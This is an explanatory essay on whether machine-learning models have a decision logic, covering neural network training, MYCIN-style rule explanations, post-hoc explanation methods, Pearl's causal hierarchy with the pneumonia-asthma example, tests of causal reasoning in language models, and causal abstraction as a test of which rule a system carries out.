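# Do machine-learning models have a decision logic, and can causal, analogical and logical structure give them one?

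## How trained models reach decisions and why they are asked for reasons

Machine learning is the practice of building computer programs, called models, from examples instead of written instructions. A model takes an input, such as a loan application or an x-ray, and calculates an output, such as a decision or a grade. Models now inform decisions about credit, medical care and welfare benefits, and the people affected often want reasons. It is disputed whether a model has reasons for its output beyond the calculation that produced it.

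A small example shows what the dispute is about. Suppose a lender knows three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they have a steady income (I), a clean repayment record (R), and a guarantor (G), someone who will repay the loan if the applicant fails to. The lender approves the loan if I and R both hold, or if G holds. There are eight possible combinations of these facts.

| Steady income (I) | Clean record (R) | Guarantor (G) | Decision |
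|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

Income on its own does not get anyone a loan, and neither does a clean record. A guarantor does.

### Weights, activations and training

A model's features are the facts it receives about a case, here I, R and G. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here "approve" and "refuse". A programmer could write this classifier in one line, as the lender's rule, or use arithmetic instead. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the arithmetic version adds I, R and twice G, subtracts 1.5, and approves the loan if the result is above zero. An applicant with income and a clean record but no guarantor scores 0.5 and gets the loan. An applicant with only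 income scores −0.5 and is refused, while one with only a guarantor scores 0.5 and is approved. The sum agrees with the table on all eight rows, although it uses four numbers in place of "and" and "or". The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are called weights, and the constant −1.5 is called a bias.

A neural network is a large number of such sums arranged in layers, with the results of one layer feeding the next. *Deep Learning* (Higham and Higham, 2018), an introduction for mathematicians, builds one with 23 weights and biases. It takes the two coordinates of a point on a map and sorts the point into one of two categories, which could stand for successful and unsuccessful oil-drilling sites. Each unit of the network, or neuron, computes its weighted sum and passes it through a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the neuron's activation. Layers between the input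 and the output are called hidden layers, and their activations are the network's internal activations. These are recomputed for each applicant, while the weights stay the same.

Training finds a model's weights and biases, whether there are 23 or billions, so nobody has to pick them by hand. The designers choose a cost function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases to reduce it. In the method that Higham and Higham describe, the algorithm picks one example at random, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error on that example, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats with another example.

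One training step on the lending data can be done on paper. All weights and the bias start at zero, so the squeezing function gives 0.5 for everybody, which is no decision. The first example is an applicant with income and a clean record but no guarantor, whom the lender approved, so the right output is 1. If the cost is half the squared gap and the step size is 1, the step raises the weights on I and R and the bias by 0.125 each. The weight on G doesn't change because this applicant had no guarantor. The output for this applicant rises to about 0.59. If the next example is an applicant with income only, whom the lender refused, the step lowers the weight on I and the bias and leaves the weight on R unchanged. After enough steps the weights can settle in roughly the proportion 1, 1, 2, though many other proportions would sort the eight rows just as well.

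Higham and Higham found that, even for their 23 numbers, a standard solver at its default settings did not always reach an acceptable solution, and no method is guaranteed to find the best one. When they added one point to their ten examples and retrained, the boundary between the two categories moved.

In bigger networks, the hidden layers come to respond to patterns that nobody specified. In image models, for example, early layers may detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Researchers call such patterns learned features, to distinguish them from the input features that a designer chooses. So a network's designers know every weight but may still be unable to tell what the weights do together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn,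 but not what they learn".

### Programs that could print their reasons

The older way to make a program decide was to write down the conditions for each decision. In an expert system, programmers collect if-then rules from specialists, and a separate piece of software, the rule interpreter, tries the rules on each case. When a rule's conditions hold, the interpreter adds the rule's conclusion to the record. The best-known example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. Under one of its rules, if an organism is gram-negative (a staining test result) and a coccus (spherical), there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

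Such a system can explain itself with little extra work. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that if the rules adequately show why the program acted, it can explain itself by printing them in English. In their sample session, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program displays Rule 037: the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and if the infection did not come from the hospital, the organism probably belongs to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the rule for which the program needs to know the family. The physician can also ask HOW the program established a fact. For the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. The program draws these replies from a record it keeps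 during the consultation of which rules it tried, whether each succeeded, and why any failed.

An expert system for the lender would have two rules: approve anyone with an income and a clean record, and approve anyone with a guarantor. Either rule would be enough to approve an applicant with all three. If the interpreter stops at the first rule that succeeds, the printout shows which rule it used, but the table of decisions records only "approve" either way.

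*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, attributes many poor answers to a lack of "support knowledge", meaning the links that explain why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. A student who did not already know a rule learned little from reading it in the printout. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) adds that the first expert systems showed which rules led to a decision but gave no information about the system's general goals and strategy. A list of fired rules therefore shows how the program reached its answer, but not whether the rules are any good.

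Physicians nevertheless wanted the explanations. The explanation facility began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and within two years it became a main line of the research. The 200 physicians the group later surveyed rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a consultation program.

### How learned weights created a demand for explanations

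Amel (2019), in *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (the name is a pen name for a French working group), explains that a career-guidance program can either apply rules that capture an adviser's expertise or learn from past cases. For images and text, learning prevailed because learned models performed far better than models that people could read. But these learned models have nothing comparable to MYCIN's rules to print. A printout of a model's weights is complete and exact. It is readable for the lending classifier, which has only four numbers, but for a model with millions of weights it is useless to almost anyone who wants a reason.

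*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) illustrates the choice lenders face between transparency and accuracy through Jane, an invented data scientist who builds loan-approval models. Jane first tries transparent models, in which a person can follow the calculation, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features. They are less accurate than she hoped, so she picks a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It is more accurate, but nobody can understand it as a whole. The bank's staff then keep asking questions, such as whether the model relies too heavily on salary and why it rejected an applicant whom the bank's own experts would have accepted.

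Engineers also ask for reasons so they can find errors, regulators so they can inspect a model's effect on customers, and customers so they can learn how the bank decides. MYCIN's designers had already faced most of these demands, but they have since become harder to meet and more pressing. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, points to bail decisions, benefit assessments and medical triage, where a person may have a right to challenge the outcome and needs some identifiable step to challenge. In these settings the model is increasingly a large language model, a network trained to produce text, and Leonelli argues that a decision tree cannot replace one.

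### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

Most of the available answers are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained. Jane goes through several. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one case and takes the reasons from that simple model. SHAP divides the credit for a decision among the features, using an averaging scheme from game theory. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have altered the result. For the applicant whom the experts would have accepted, Jane's method identifies a single missed payment, without which the model would have approved the loan.

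In the lending table, the refused applicant with an income and nothing else has two such counterfactuals. Either a clean record or a guarantor would have secured the loan. A method can find both by changing one input at a time and watching the decision, without examining the classifier's internals. It therefore works on any classifier, but it gives the same explanation for the lender's written rule and the weighted sum.

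*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) holds that an explanation of a single decision should at least reveal something about the model that the decision itself does not. Without assumptions about how simple or well-behaved the model is, common methods fail to meet this standard. The paper informally conjectures that such explanations can be useful for every case only if the model was already simple, which is discouraging because people turn to these methods when it is not. Whether an explanation is also faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the decision, is a separate question.

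The alternative is to build the model so that its explanation is also its calculation. A well-known attempt is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of concepts (properties with human names) and then decides from those predictions alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. The first part of the network predicts ten clinical concepts from the image, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the second part calculates the grade from only those ten values. To get this structure, the designers give one layer of an ordinary network exactly ten neurons and train each to match a radiologist's label for one concept.

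This lets users correct the model in a way that MYCIN's users would have recognised. A radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite that one value, and the model recalculates the grade. The change shows what the grade depends on in the model, but not what causes arthritis in a knee. Koh and colleagues note that a model may rely on swelling because swelling accompanies arthritis, even if it does not cause the disease.

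The restriction had little effect on accuracy in their tests. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck versions had a slightly smaller error than the standard network (0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level scale). On photographs of 200 bird species, the best version misidentified 19.9 per cent, against 17.5 per cent for the standard one. When the researchers tried to extract the same clinical concepts from the standard network after training, the error was clearly larger, at 0.68 against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. A bottleneck model for the lender would predict I, R and G from a folder of bank statements and letters, then decide from those three values.

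### The charge

Leonelli considers the lack of structured reasoning in today's systems a deeper problem than the shortage of explanations. Many critics share some version of this view. They argue that most machine-learning models store statistical associations between inputs and outcomes but no explicit decision logic, so there is nothing definite for an explanation of a model's output to describe.

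Two things are associated, as the term is used here, if knowing one changes the probability of the other, whatever the cause. A decision logic is the steps and conditions by which a system gets from an input to a decision. The lending classifier is a difficult case for both sides. Its weights can come from fitting examples alone, yet it decides all eight cases as the lender's rule does. It could have the lender's logic, a different logic that gives the same decisions, or none.

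Researchers who at least partly accept that trained models lack a decision logic have proposed building decisions from causal graphs, comparisons with past cases, analogies based on matched relations, or logical rules. The question for these systems, as for ordinary trained models, is whether an explanation describes how the system reached its decision or only agrees with the result.

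## The argument that fitting data yields only associations

The charge against trained models has five steps:

1. Training rewards a model only for fitting its data.
2. Such data fix only associations.
3. The trained model therefore encodes only associations.
4. A decision logic is more than a set of associations.
5. An explanation of the model's decisions therefore has no logic to report.

The last two steps depend on what a decision logic is, which the next section covers. The first three are about learning, and a theorem supports the critics on these. How much the theorem proves depends on what the training data contain.

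### Three versions of the charge

The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining.

At the level of association, one asks how seeing x should change one's expectation of y. The formula is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x holds. A shop's records can show, for example, whether customers who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss. At the level of intervention, one asks what happens if somebody acts. The formula is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if somebody makes x hold. Sales records alone do not show what would happen if the shop doubled its price, because earlier price rises may have happened in different circumstances. At the level of counterfactuals,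 one asks what would have happened if something had been different, for example whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. The formula is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

*Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), gives an example of why the "do" matters. A farmer learns something about the season, and so about the chance of rain, by noticing that the lawn sprinkler is on, but not by turning it on.

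Seeing and doing can even give opposite answers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which physicians prescribe a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are naturally resistant to the disease. Because of that resistance, the drug looks effective: 74 per cent of patients who take it survive, compared with 32 per cent of the others. But only 25 per cent would survive if everybody took it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did.

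Pearl holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A learner that optimises some property of the observed data, without referring to anything outside them, stays at the level of association however clever its training objective is. This applies to deep learning as well as to textbook curve-fitting.

Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, distinguishes model-based from function-based AI systems by how engineers build them. To find a dog wearing a hat in a photograph, a model-based system would represent knowledge about dogs and hats and reason with it, while a function-based system would fit a function from pixels to labels. For Darwiche, the surprise of recent AI is how many abilities that people associate with thinking turned out to be functions simple enough to fit. Darwiche does not class AlphaGo,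 the program that beat the world champion at Go, as function-based, because it combined neural networks with several older techniques, including search through possible moves.

A system can learn only by fitting data and still end up with an explicit model, so the contrast between the two is less sharp than it looks. In *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019) found no agreed definition of a model-based representation, only typical properties, such as having symbols that refer to things in the world and being readable by people. They also point out that some methods learn such representations from data. Inductive logic programming, for example, takes in cases and produces logical rules.

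An older objection concerns the structure of representations rather than causes. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They accepted that networks have states that represent things, but argued that connectionists give these states no internal structure like that of a sentence. Anyone who understands "the bank sued the borrower" also understands "the borrower sued the bank", and a system that composes its thoughts from parts will understand both if it understands either. A network that has only learned which outputs go with which inputs might handle one sentence but not the other. *Systematicity redux* restates the objection as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain this pattern, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if they explain it by having the network implement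 a system of symbols, they have no alternative to symbols. The objection therefore does not rule out that a network might implement such a system.

### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical project from the mid-1990s that has become the standard example of the argument that fitting data yields only associations. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

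The rule reflected a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then learn that pregnancy lowers risk.

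### One table, two sets of causes

A structural causal model lets us ask precisely whether a better learner could have found the truth in the same records. As Bareinboim and colleagues define it, such a model has background variables, which stand for everything outside the model, and a probability for each of their values. Every other variable has one equation, which gives its value from its causes and the background variables. To represent an intervention on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged.

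The following numbers are invented. A hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients:

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| No asthma, ordinary care | 9,000 | 990 | 11% |

Two different structural causal models produce this table. In both, one patient in ten has asthma and, independently, nine in ten have a severe form of pneumonia. Physicians send a patient to intensive care if the patient has asthma and the pneumonia is severe, but the records leave severity out. Each patient also draws a number from 1 to 100, which stands for luck, and dies if the number is no higher than a certain threshold. The models differ only in the threshold:

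| Patient | Threshold if care saves lives | Threshold if asthma protects |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 11 | 11 |
| Asthma, mild pneumonia | 5 | 5 |
| Asthma, severe pneumonia, intensive care | 5 | 5 |
| Asthma, severe pneumonia, ordinary care | 35 | 5 |

In its normal running, the hospital sends every asthmatic patient with severe pneumonia to intensive care, so nobody is ever in the last row. The two models therefore give the same records, and collecting more would not help tell the models apart.

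If the hospital closed its intensive care unit, "ordinary care" would replace the equation for care. If intensive care saves lives, 315 of the 900 severely ill asthmatic patients and 5 of the 100 mildly ill ones would then die, a death rate of 32 per cent. If asthma protects, the rate would stay at 5 per cent.

The hospital needs to know the death rate if it gave all asthmatic patients ordinary care, P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)), which is 32 per cent in one model and 5 per cent in the other. This is easily confused with P(death | asthma, ordinary care), the death rate among asthmatic patients who did go without intensive care. The records contain a hundred such patients, of whom only 5 per cent died. That rate is low in both models because only mildly ill patients went without intensive care.

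The models also imply different outcomes for individual patients. Of the 855 severely ill asthmatic patients who survived intensive care, 270 drew a number between 6 and 35. If intensive care saves lives, those 270 would have died without it, but if asthma itself is protective, all 855 would have survived without it.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that the three levels remain distinct for almost any structural causal model. In their terms, a higher level almost never collapses to a lower one, so a model can match the true one on every lower-level question and still differ from it on some higher-level question.

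"Almost" here means that if one picks a structural causal model at random, using any smooth probability distribution, the probability of picking one in which levels collapse is zero. Exceptions exist only between the levels of doing and imagining. The levels of seeing and doing never collapse, because for every structural causal model there is another with the same observational probabilities but different effects of intervening. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also proves this, with the proviso "without assumptions", and adds that researchers usually get past the barrier by assuming that some causal models can be ruled out.

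Similarly, knowing the effects of actions is usually not enough to determine what would have happened under a different action. Suppose a trial finds that half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. No trial can tell these cases apart. If the treatment does nothing, a patient who died under it would have died anyway, but if it saves half and kills half, that patient would have lived without it.

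The proviso about assumptions matters because data and assumptions together can yield conclusions that data alone cannot. In the harmful-drug example, the records show who had high blood pressure. Suppose an analyst also knows that blood pressure influenced both who got the drug and who survived, and that nothing else influenced both. The analyst can then take the survival rates of drug-takers with and without high blood pressure, weight them by the shares of the whole population with and without it, and add the results. In symbols, P(y | do(x)) is the sum of P(y | x, z)P(z) over the values of z. All drug-takers with high blood pressure survive, and about 1.6 per cent of those without it do. Since 23.75 per cent of the population have high blood pressure, the sum is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or about 0.25, which is the correct survival rate if everybody is given the drug. The analyst can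 get every number in this calculation from the records, but needs the causal assumptions to know that it is the right calculation.

So the second step of the charge holds when the data are purely observational and the learner assumes nothing about causes. Real learners have built-in preferences for some patterns over others, and these may happen to favour the true causes, though they evidently did not in the pneumonia records.

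### What language models learn from

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) applies the theorem to current AI. On this view, any system that learns only from observational data, including virtually all large language models, is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". If these models seem to reason about causes, the ability must come from regularities in their training data.

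Applying this argument to language models goes further than the theorem does. The theorem concerns records of variables, such as asthma, care and death, observed without intervention. Language models learn from text, which includes trial reports, textbooks and repair manuals. A sentence saying that deaths rose when a hospital withheld intensive care reports the result of an intervention, even though the model receives it as a string of words like any other. Pearl requires information from the level of the question or above, and such sentences supply it. His framework for causal inference also accepts data from controlled experiments.

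The model may then only be repeating what people found out, as Fokoué could reply, but most physicians also know about asthma from reading.

Some systems run their own experiments. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards, and Bareinboim and colleagues give this as their machine-learning example of doing. These experiments help only with the variables that the program's actions affect. A chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers can learn which answers raise the ratings, but it does not learn what happens to asthmatic patients on an ordinary ward.

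A weaker form of the third step is easier to defend. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of causal models in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, while the description needed for questions about interventions grows with the square of the model's size. The paper concludes that, in the worst cases, training on observational prediction need not produce competence about interventions. This is a much weaker claim than "provably restricted", but it fits the pneumonia models, which learned only from hospital records.

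### What a robust system must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what a system must have learned if it still decides well when its environment changes. Their example is a physician who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who must judge their risks without trial and error.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some facts and makes a decision, which earns a payoff. The environment can change through interventions on its variables, including mixtures, in which one intervention happens with some probability and another happens otherwise. They prove that, for almost all such tasks, an agent's best decisions under all these changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff. An agent's regret is the difference between the best achievable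 average payoff and its own. If the regret is small, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose, using the invented pneumonia numbers, that an agent earns the best payoff by flagging asthmatic patients whenever their risk of death is above 14 per cent, and that the flag has no effect on their treatment. The agent learns that, in a new ward, a random fraction q of these patients will get ordinary care and the rest intensive care. If care saves lives, the death rate is 5 + 27q per cent, so a perfect agent starts flagging when q passes one third. If asthma itself protects patients, the agent never starts flagging. An observer who sees the switch at one third, and knows that the death rate under intensive care is 5 per cent, can calculate that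 the rate under ordinary care is 32 per cent, which the hospital's table could not show.

The pneumonia project would not have met the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, whereas admitting a patient changes the patient's chances. Richens and Everitt expected that the result could be extended, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends it to such cases. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with a large set of changes. If the agent copes with fewer, its decisions probably reveal only part of the causal model.

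Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, and without that model it cannot be robust. Their theorem therefore agrees with the causal hierarchy theorem. If a model has learned only associations, we should expect it to fail under some changes, and anyone who claims that it is robust must explain where it got its causal information. Finding out whether a given model is robust requires testing it.

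### Tests of causal reasoning in language models

One of the larger recent tests is METER. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, collected 4,145 short passages and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each, one per level, with five options. In their sample passage, a man has a blocked coronary artery. The questions ask what caused the lack of blood to his heart muscle, what to expect from a procedure that reopens the artery, and whether less muscle would have died if the first screening had found the blockage. Guessing would score 20 per cent. Without worked examples in the prompt, three of the models scored as follows:

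| Model | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |

The decline from left to right is what we would expect from Pearl's hierarchy, but the scores in the last two columns are far above guessing. Neither result does much to settle whether fitting data yields only associations. The first column tests whether a model can find a cause in a passage, which is already more than association in Pearl's sense. The passages also provide causal information, so a model can answer the harder questions by applying what it has just read. Li and colleagues found that wrong answers at the first level mostly came from irrelevant details in the passage, while at the higher levels the models strayed from the passage.

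Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models reason about causes or recall causal statements from their training text. They wrote questions from news published after the models' training data ended. All four models they compared did markedly worse on these questions than on older question sets. Claude 3 Opus scored below 70 per cent on the hard version, and Llama 2 got about half right. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge. However, the hard version also contained deliberately misleading causal claims, so the lower scores may not be due only to the newer material. All four models are also several generations old.

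Results for newer models are mixed. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) tests models that take both images and text. From the baseline to the constrained condition, GPT-5.5's score for discovering causal relations in an image stayed at 82.3 per cent, while its score for predicting the outcome of an intervention fell from 94.2 to 76.6. *CausalGame* (2026) tests models as agents in games. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 points and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4. In the scenario labelled as a shift of environment, both scored 32, and four other models scored between 31 and 34. The models therefore did poorly on the kind of task that Richens and Everitt's theorem links to causal knowledge, although one scenario is weak evidence.

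The worst scores may be due more to the test than to the models. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports results on 1,200 questions from CounterBench, where guessing scores 50 per cent. GPT-3.5 got 48.6 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, got 49.3, or 52.1 when allowed to reason first. A random forest trained on the task got 79.1. A random forest cannot follow an argument about causes, so the questions probably contain surface patterns that give away the expected answer. The language models' scores also barely changed over several generations of progress, so it is doubtful that they measure ability at all. GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model in any of these tests, and stronger models have since come out.

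### Two claims under one name

The tests show what models can do with causal questions but leave open how they arrive at their answers, and the word "association" can confuse that second issue. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) defends a modest version of the view that learning consists of forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. Image classifiers, language models and game-playing programs all learn largely by gradually correcting errors, much as associationists supposed. But Rothschild adds that these systems also depend on architectures that no associationist had imagined. Fodor and Pylyshyn had dismissed connectionist learning as "a sort of statistical modeling", and Rothschild answers that statistical modelling turned out to be very powerful. If this is right, a system can learn by association and still acquire more than a list of associations.

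The argument that models have no decision logic because they learn only associations confuses two claims. The first is that a model contains only associations between things in the world, such as asthma and death. The second is that the model's own computation has no definite steps. Pearl's argument and the causal hierarchy theorem support the first claim for some models, but the second does not follow from it, and only the second would mean that there is nothing for an explanation to describe.

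The pneumonia models are a clear counterexample. The rule learner's asthma rule was readable. Logistic regression, a weighted sum like the lending classifier, had a negative weight on asthma, which the researchers could change to zero or make positive. Caruana and colleagues later trained a third kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. It too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons.

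All three models followed definite steps but were wrong about how asthma affects people. If a physician asked why a patient had received a low score, "because the patient has asthma" could be a faithful explanation, but it would be dangerous to send the patient home for that reason.

A neural network is harder to interpret, but its computation is just as definite. Each activation follows from earlier ones by a known equation, so the network is itself a structural causal model. Its engineers can set an activation to a chosen value and see how the output changes, as researchers do when they look for algorithms inside trained networks. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits what can be learned from observation alone, and the engineers can also intervene.

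A system's decisions can also contain causal information even if the system doesn't use causal reasoning to reach them. A table listing the best decision for every patient in every possible ward would contain all the information that Richens and Everitt require of a causal model, but its only computation would be finding the right row. Likewise, a network designed around a causal graph might be right about the world even if its explanations don't describe how it decides.

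Of the critics' arguments, Fodor and Pylyshyn's comes closest to the second claim because it concerns the form of a network's internal states. Settling that claim requires an account of what the steps of a decision would be, and then evidence from inside the network, rather than a theorem about what data can determine.

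## What it takes to have a decision logic

The fourth step of the charge is that a decision logic is more than a set of associations. To judge this step, we need to know what else a decision logic requires.

Philosophers and linguists have argued over a similar question about grammar. The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined Danish schoolboys learning English at two schools. One school teaches old-fashioned rules modelled on Latin and the other teaches a streamlined system, but both sets of rules allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, and both sets of rules fit what every boy says, but each set guides only the boys who learned it.

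For Quine, behavior fits a rule if the rule truly describes it, as a falling stone's motion fits the law of falling bodies. To guide behavior, a rule must help cause it, and Quine holds that a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows the rule and can state it. By that standard, hardly any rules guide native speakers of English.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers believed in something between the two. They held that native speakers follow rules they cannot state, and that if two grammars allow the same sentences, speakers may still be following one and not the other. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what could count as evidence for it. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Observing which sentences people accept will not show which grammar they follow, because both grammars allow the same sentences. Nor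 will it help to ask people which division is right, because linguists do not yet know what that question means. Quine thought the evidence would have to come from other behaviour, such as which inferences speakers are disposed to make.

### Fitting, carrying out and consulting a rule

The dispute about trained models needs all three of these positions, in a form that applies to machines:

- A system **fits** a rule if it gives the outputs that the rule would give, by whatever means.
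- It **carries out** a rule if it has internal states that stand for the rule's steps and cause the output as the rule says.
- It **consults** a rule if it decides by reading a rule that is written down explicitly inside it.

MYCIN carried out its rules. The lending classifier from the first section fits the lender's rule, since its outputs match all eight rows of the table. Whether it also carries out the rule depends on how it calculates those outputs.

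Carrying out is the grade that matters for the charge, and it is the one that Quine found obscure. If a decision logic required only fitting, every accurate model would have one, and any explanation that predicted the right decisions would be as good as any other. If it required consulting, ordinary neural networks would lack one, because nobody writes rules into them. But the fifth step of the charge would then fail, since an explanation could still describe steps that a network carries out without a written rule.

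The philosopher Martin Davies proposed that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if its processing is causally systematic. Roughly, this means that when the rule treats many cases alike for one reason, a single cause inside the system must be at work in all of them. One objection is that this criterion groups networks that spread information over many neurons with look-up tables. Applying the criterion to such networks requires a way to find the common cause when no single neuron contains it.

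In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) argue that a truly explainable system would produce its own line of reasoning. They call a system interpretable if users can study how it calculates its outputs, and comprehensible if it emits symbols, such as the names of objects in a photograph, that help users relate the input to the output. In both cases, users still have to put the explanation together, and people with different background knowledge may arrive at different explanations. Doran and colleagues suggest adding a reasoning engine to a comprehensible model. If the model classifies a photograph as a factory and names the objects in it, the engine would use a store of facts about such objects to deduce how they bear on the classification.

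This standard concerns the explanations a system gives its users, which may differ from how it decides. The engine's deduction could be valid even if the model had relied on the grey background of the photograph. If the engine itself made the decision, the deduction would be a faithful explanation, and the system would be consulting its store of facts. Conversely, a system that offers no reasoning may still carry out a rule.

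### Two programs with the same outputs

Suppose the lender has two programs. The lookup program stores the eight rows of the lending table, numbered 1 to 8. It finds the applicant's row and returns the decision there. The stepwise program first works out whether the applicant has both a steady income and a clean record, and stores the answer, "yes" or "no", in a variable A. It then approves the loan if A is "yes" or there is a guarantor. The programs agree on every applicant, so we can't tell them apart by testing their outputs.

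An engineer can learn more by changing the programs' internal states. Suppose the lender approves an applicant who has an income and a clean record but no guarantor, and refuses another who has only an income. The engineer runs the stepwise program on both. In the refused applicant's run, the engineer waits until the program has stored A = "no" (A is "income and clean record"), then replaces that value with the "yes" from the approved applicant's run. The program continues as usual and approves the loan. The engineer can't do this with the lookup program, because it has only the row number and no separate state for "income and clean record" to copy.

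Copying the whole row number from the approved applicant would also turn the refusal into an approval, so that swap alone does not distinguish the programs. A second swap does, by copying the state from an applicant with only an income into the run of an applicant with only a guarantor. In the stepwise program, A was already "no" and stays "no", so the guarantor still secures the loan. In the lookup program, the copied row number also encodes "no guarantor", so the program refuses the loan.

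Swaps can also settle the kind of question that Quine asked about ABC. A third program could check whether the applicant has an income or a guarantor, then whether the applicant has a clean record or a guarantor, and approve if both are true. This regrouped rule gives the same eight decisions as the stepwise program's rule, so each program fits both rules. They carry out different rules, though, because the third program has a state for "clean record or guarantor", which the stepwise program lacks, and has no state for "income and clean record".

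*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property. A meets all three, so by this standard it does represent something. After the swap, it wrongly registers a clean record for the refused applicant, and the program makes the mistake one would expect from that error.

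### Causal abstraction

The general version of this test is called causal abstraction. It compares a detailed system, such as a neural network, with a simpler algorithm. Both are structural causal models, so an engineer can intervene on either. A mapping translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on either have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

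τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's states to the algorithm's. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same answer as translating the intervention with ω and running the algorithm under it.

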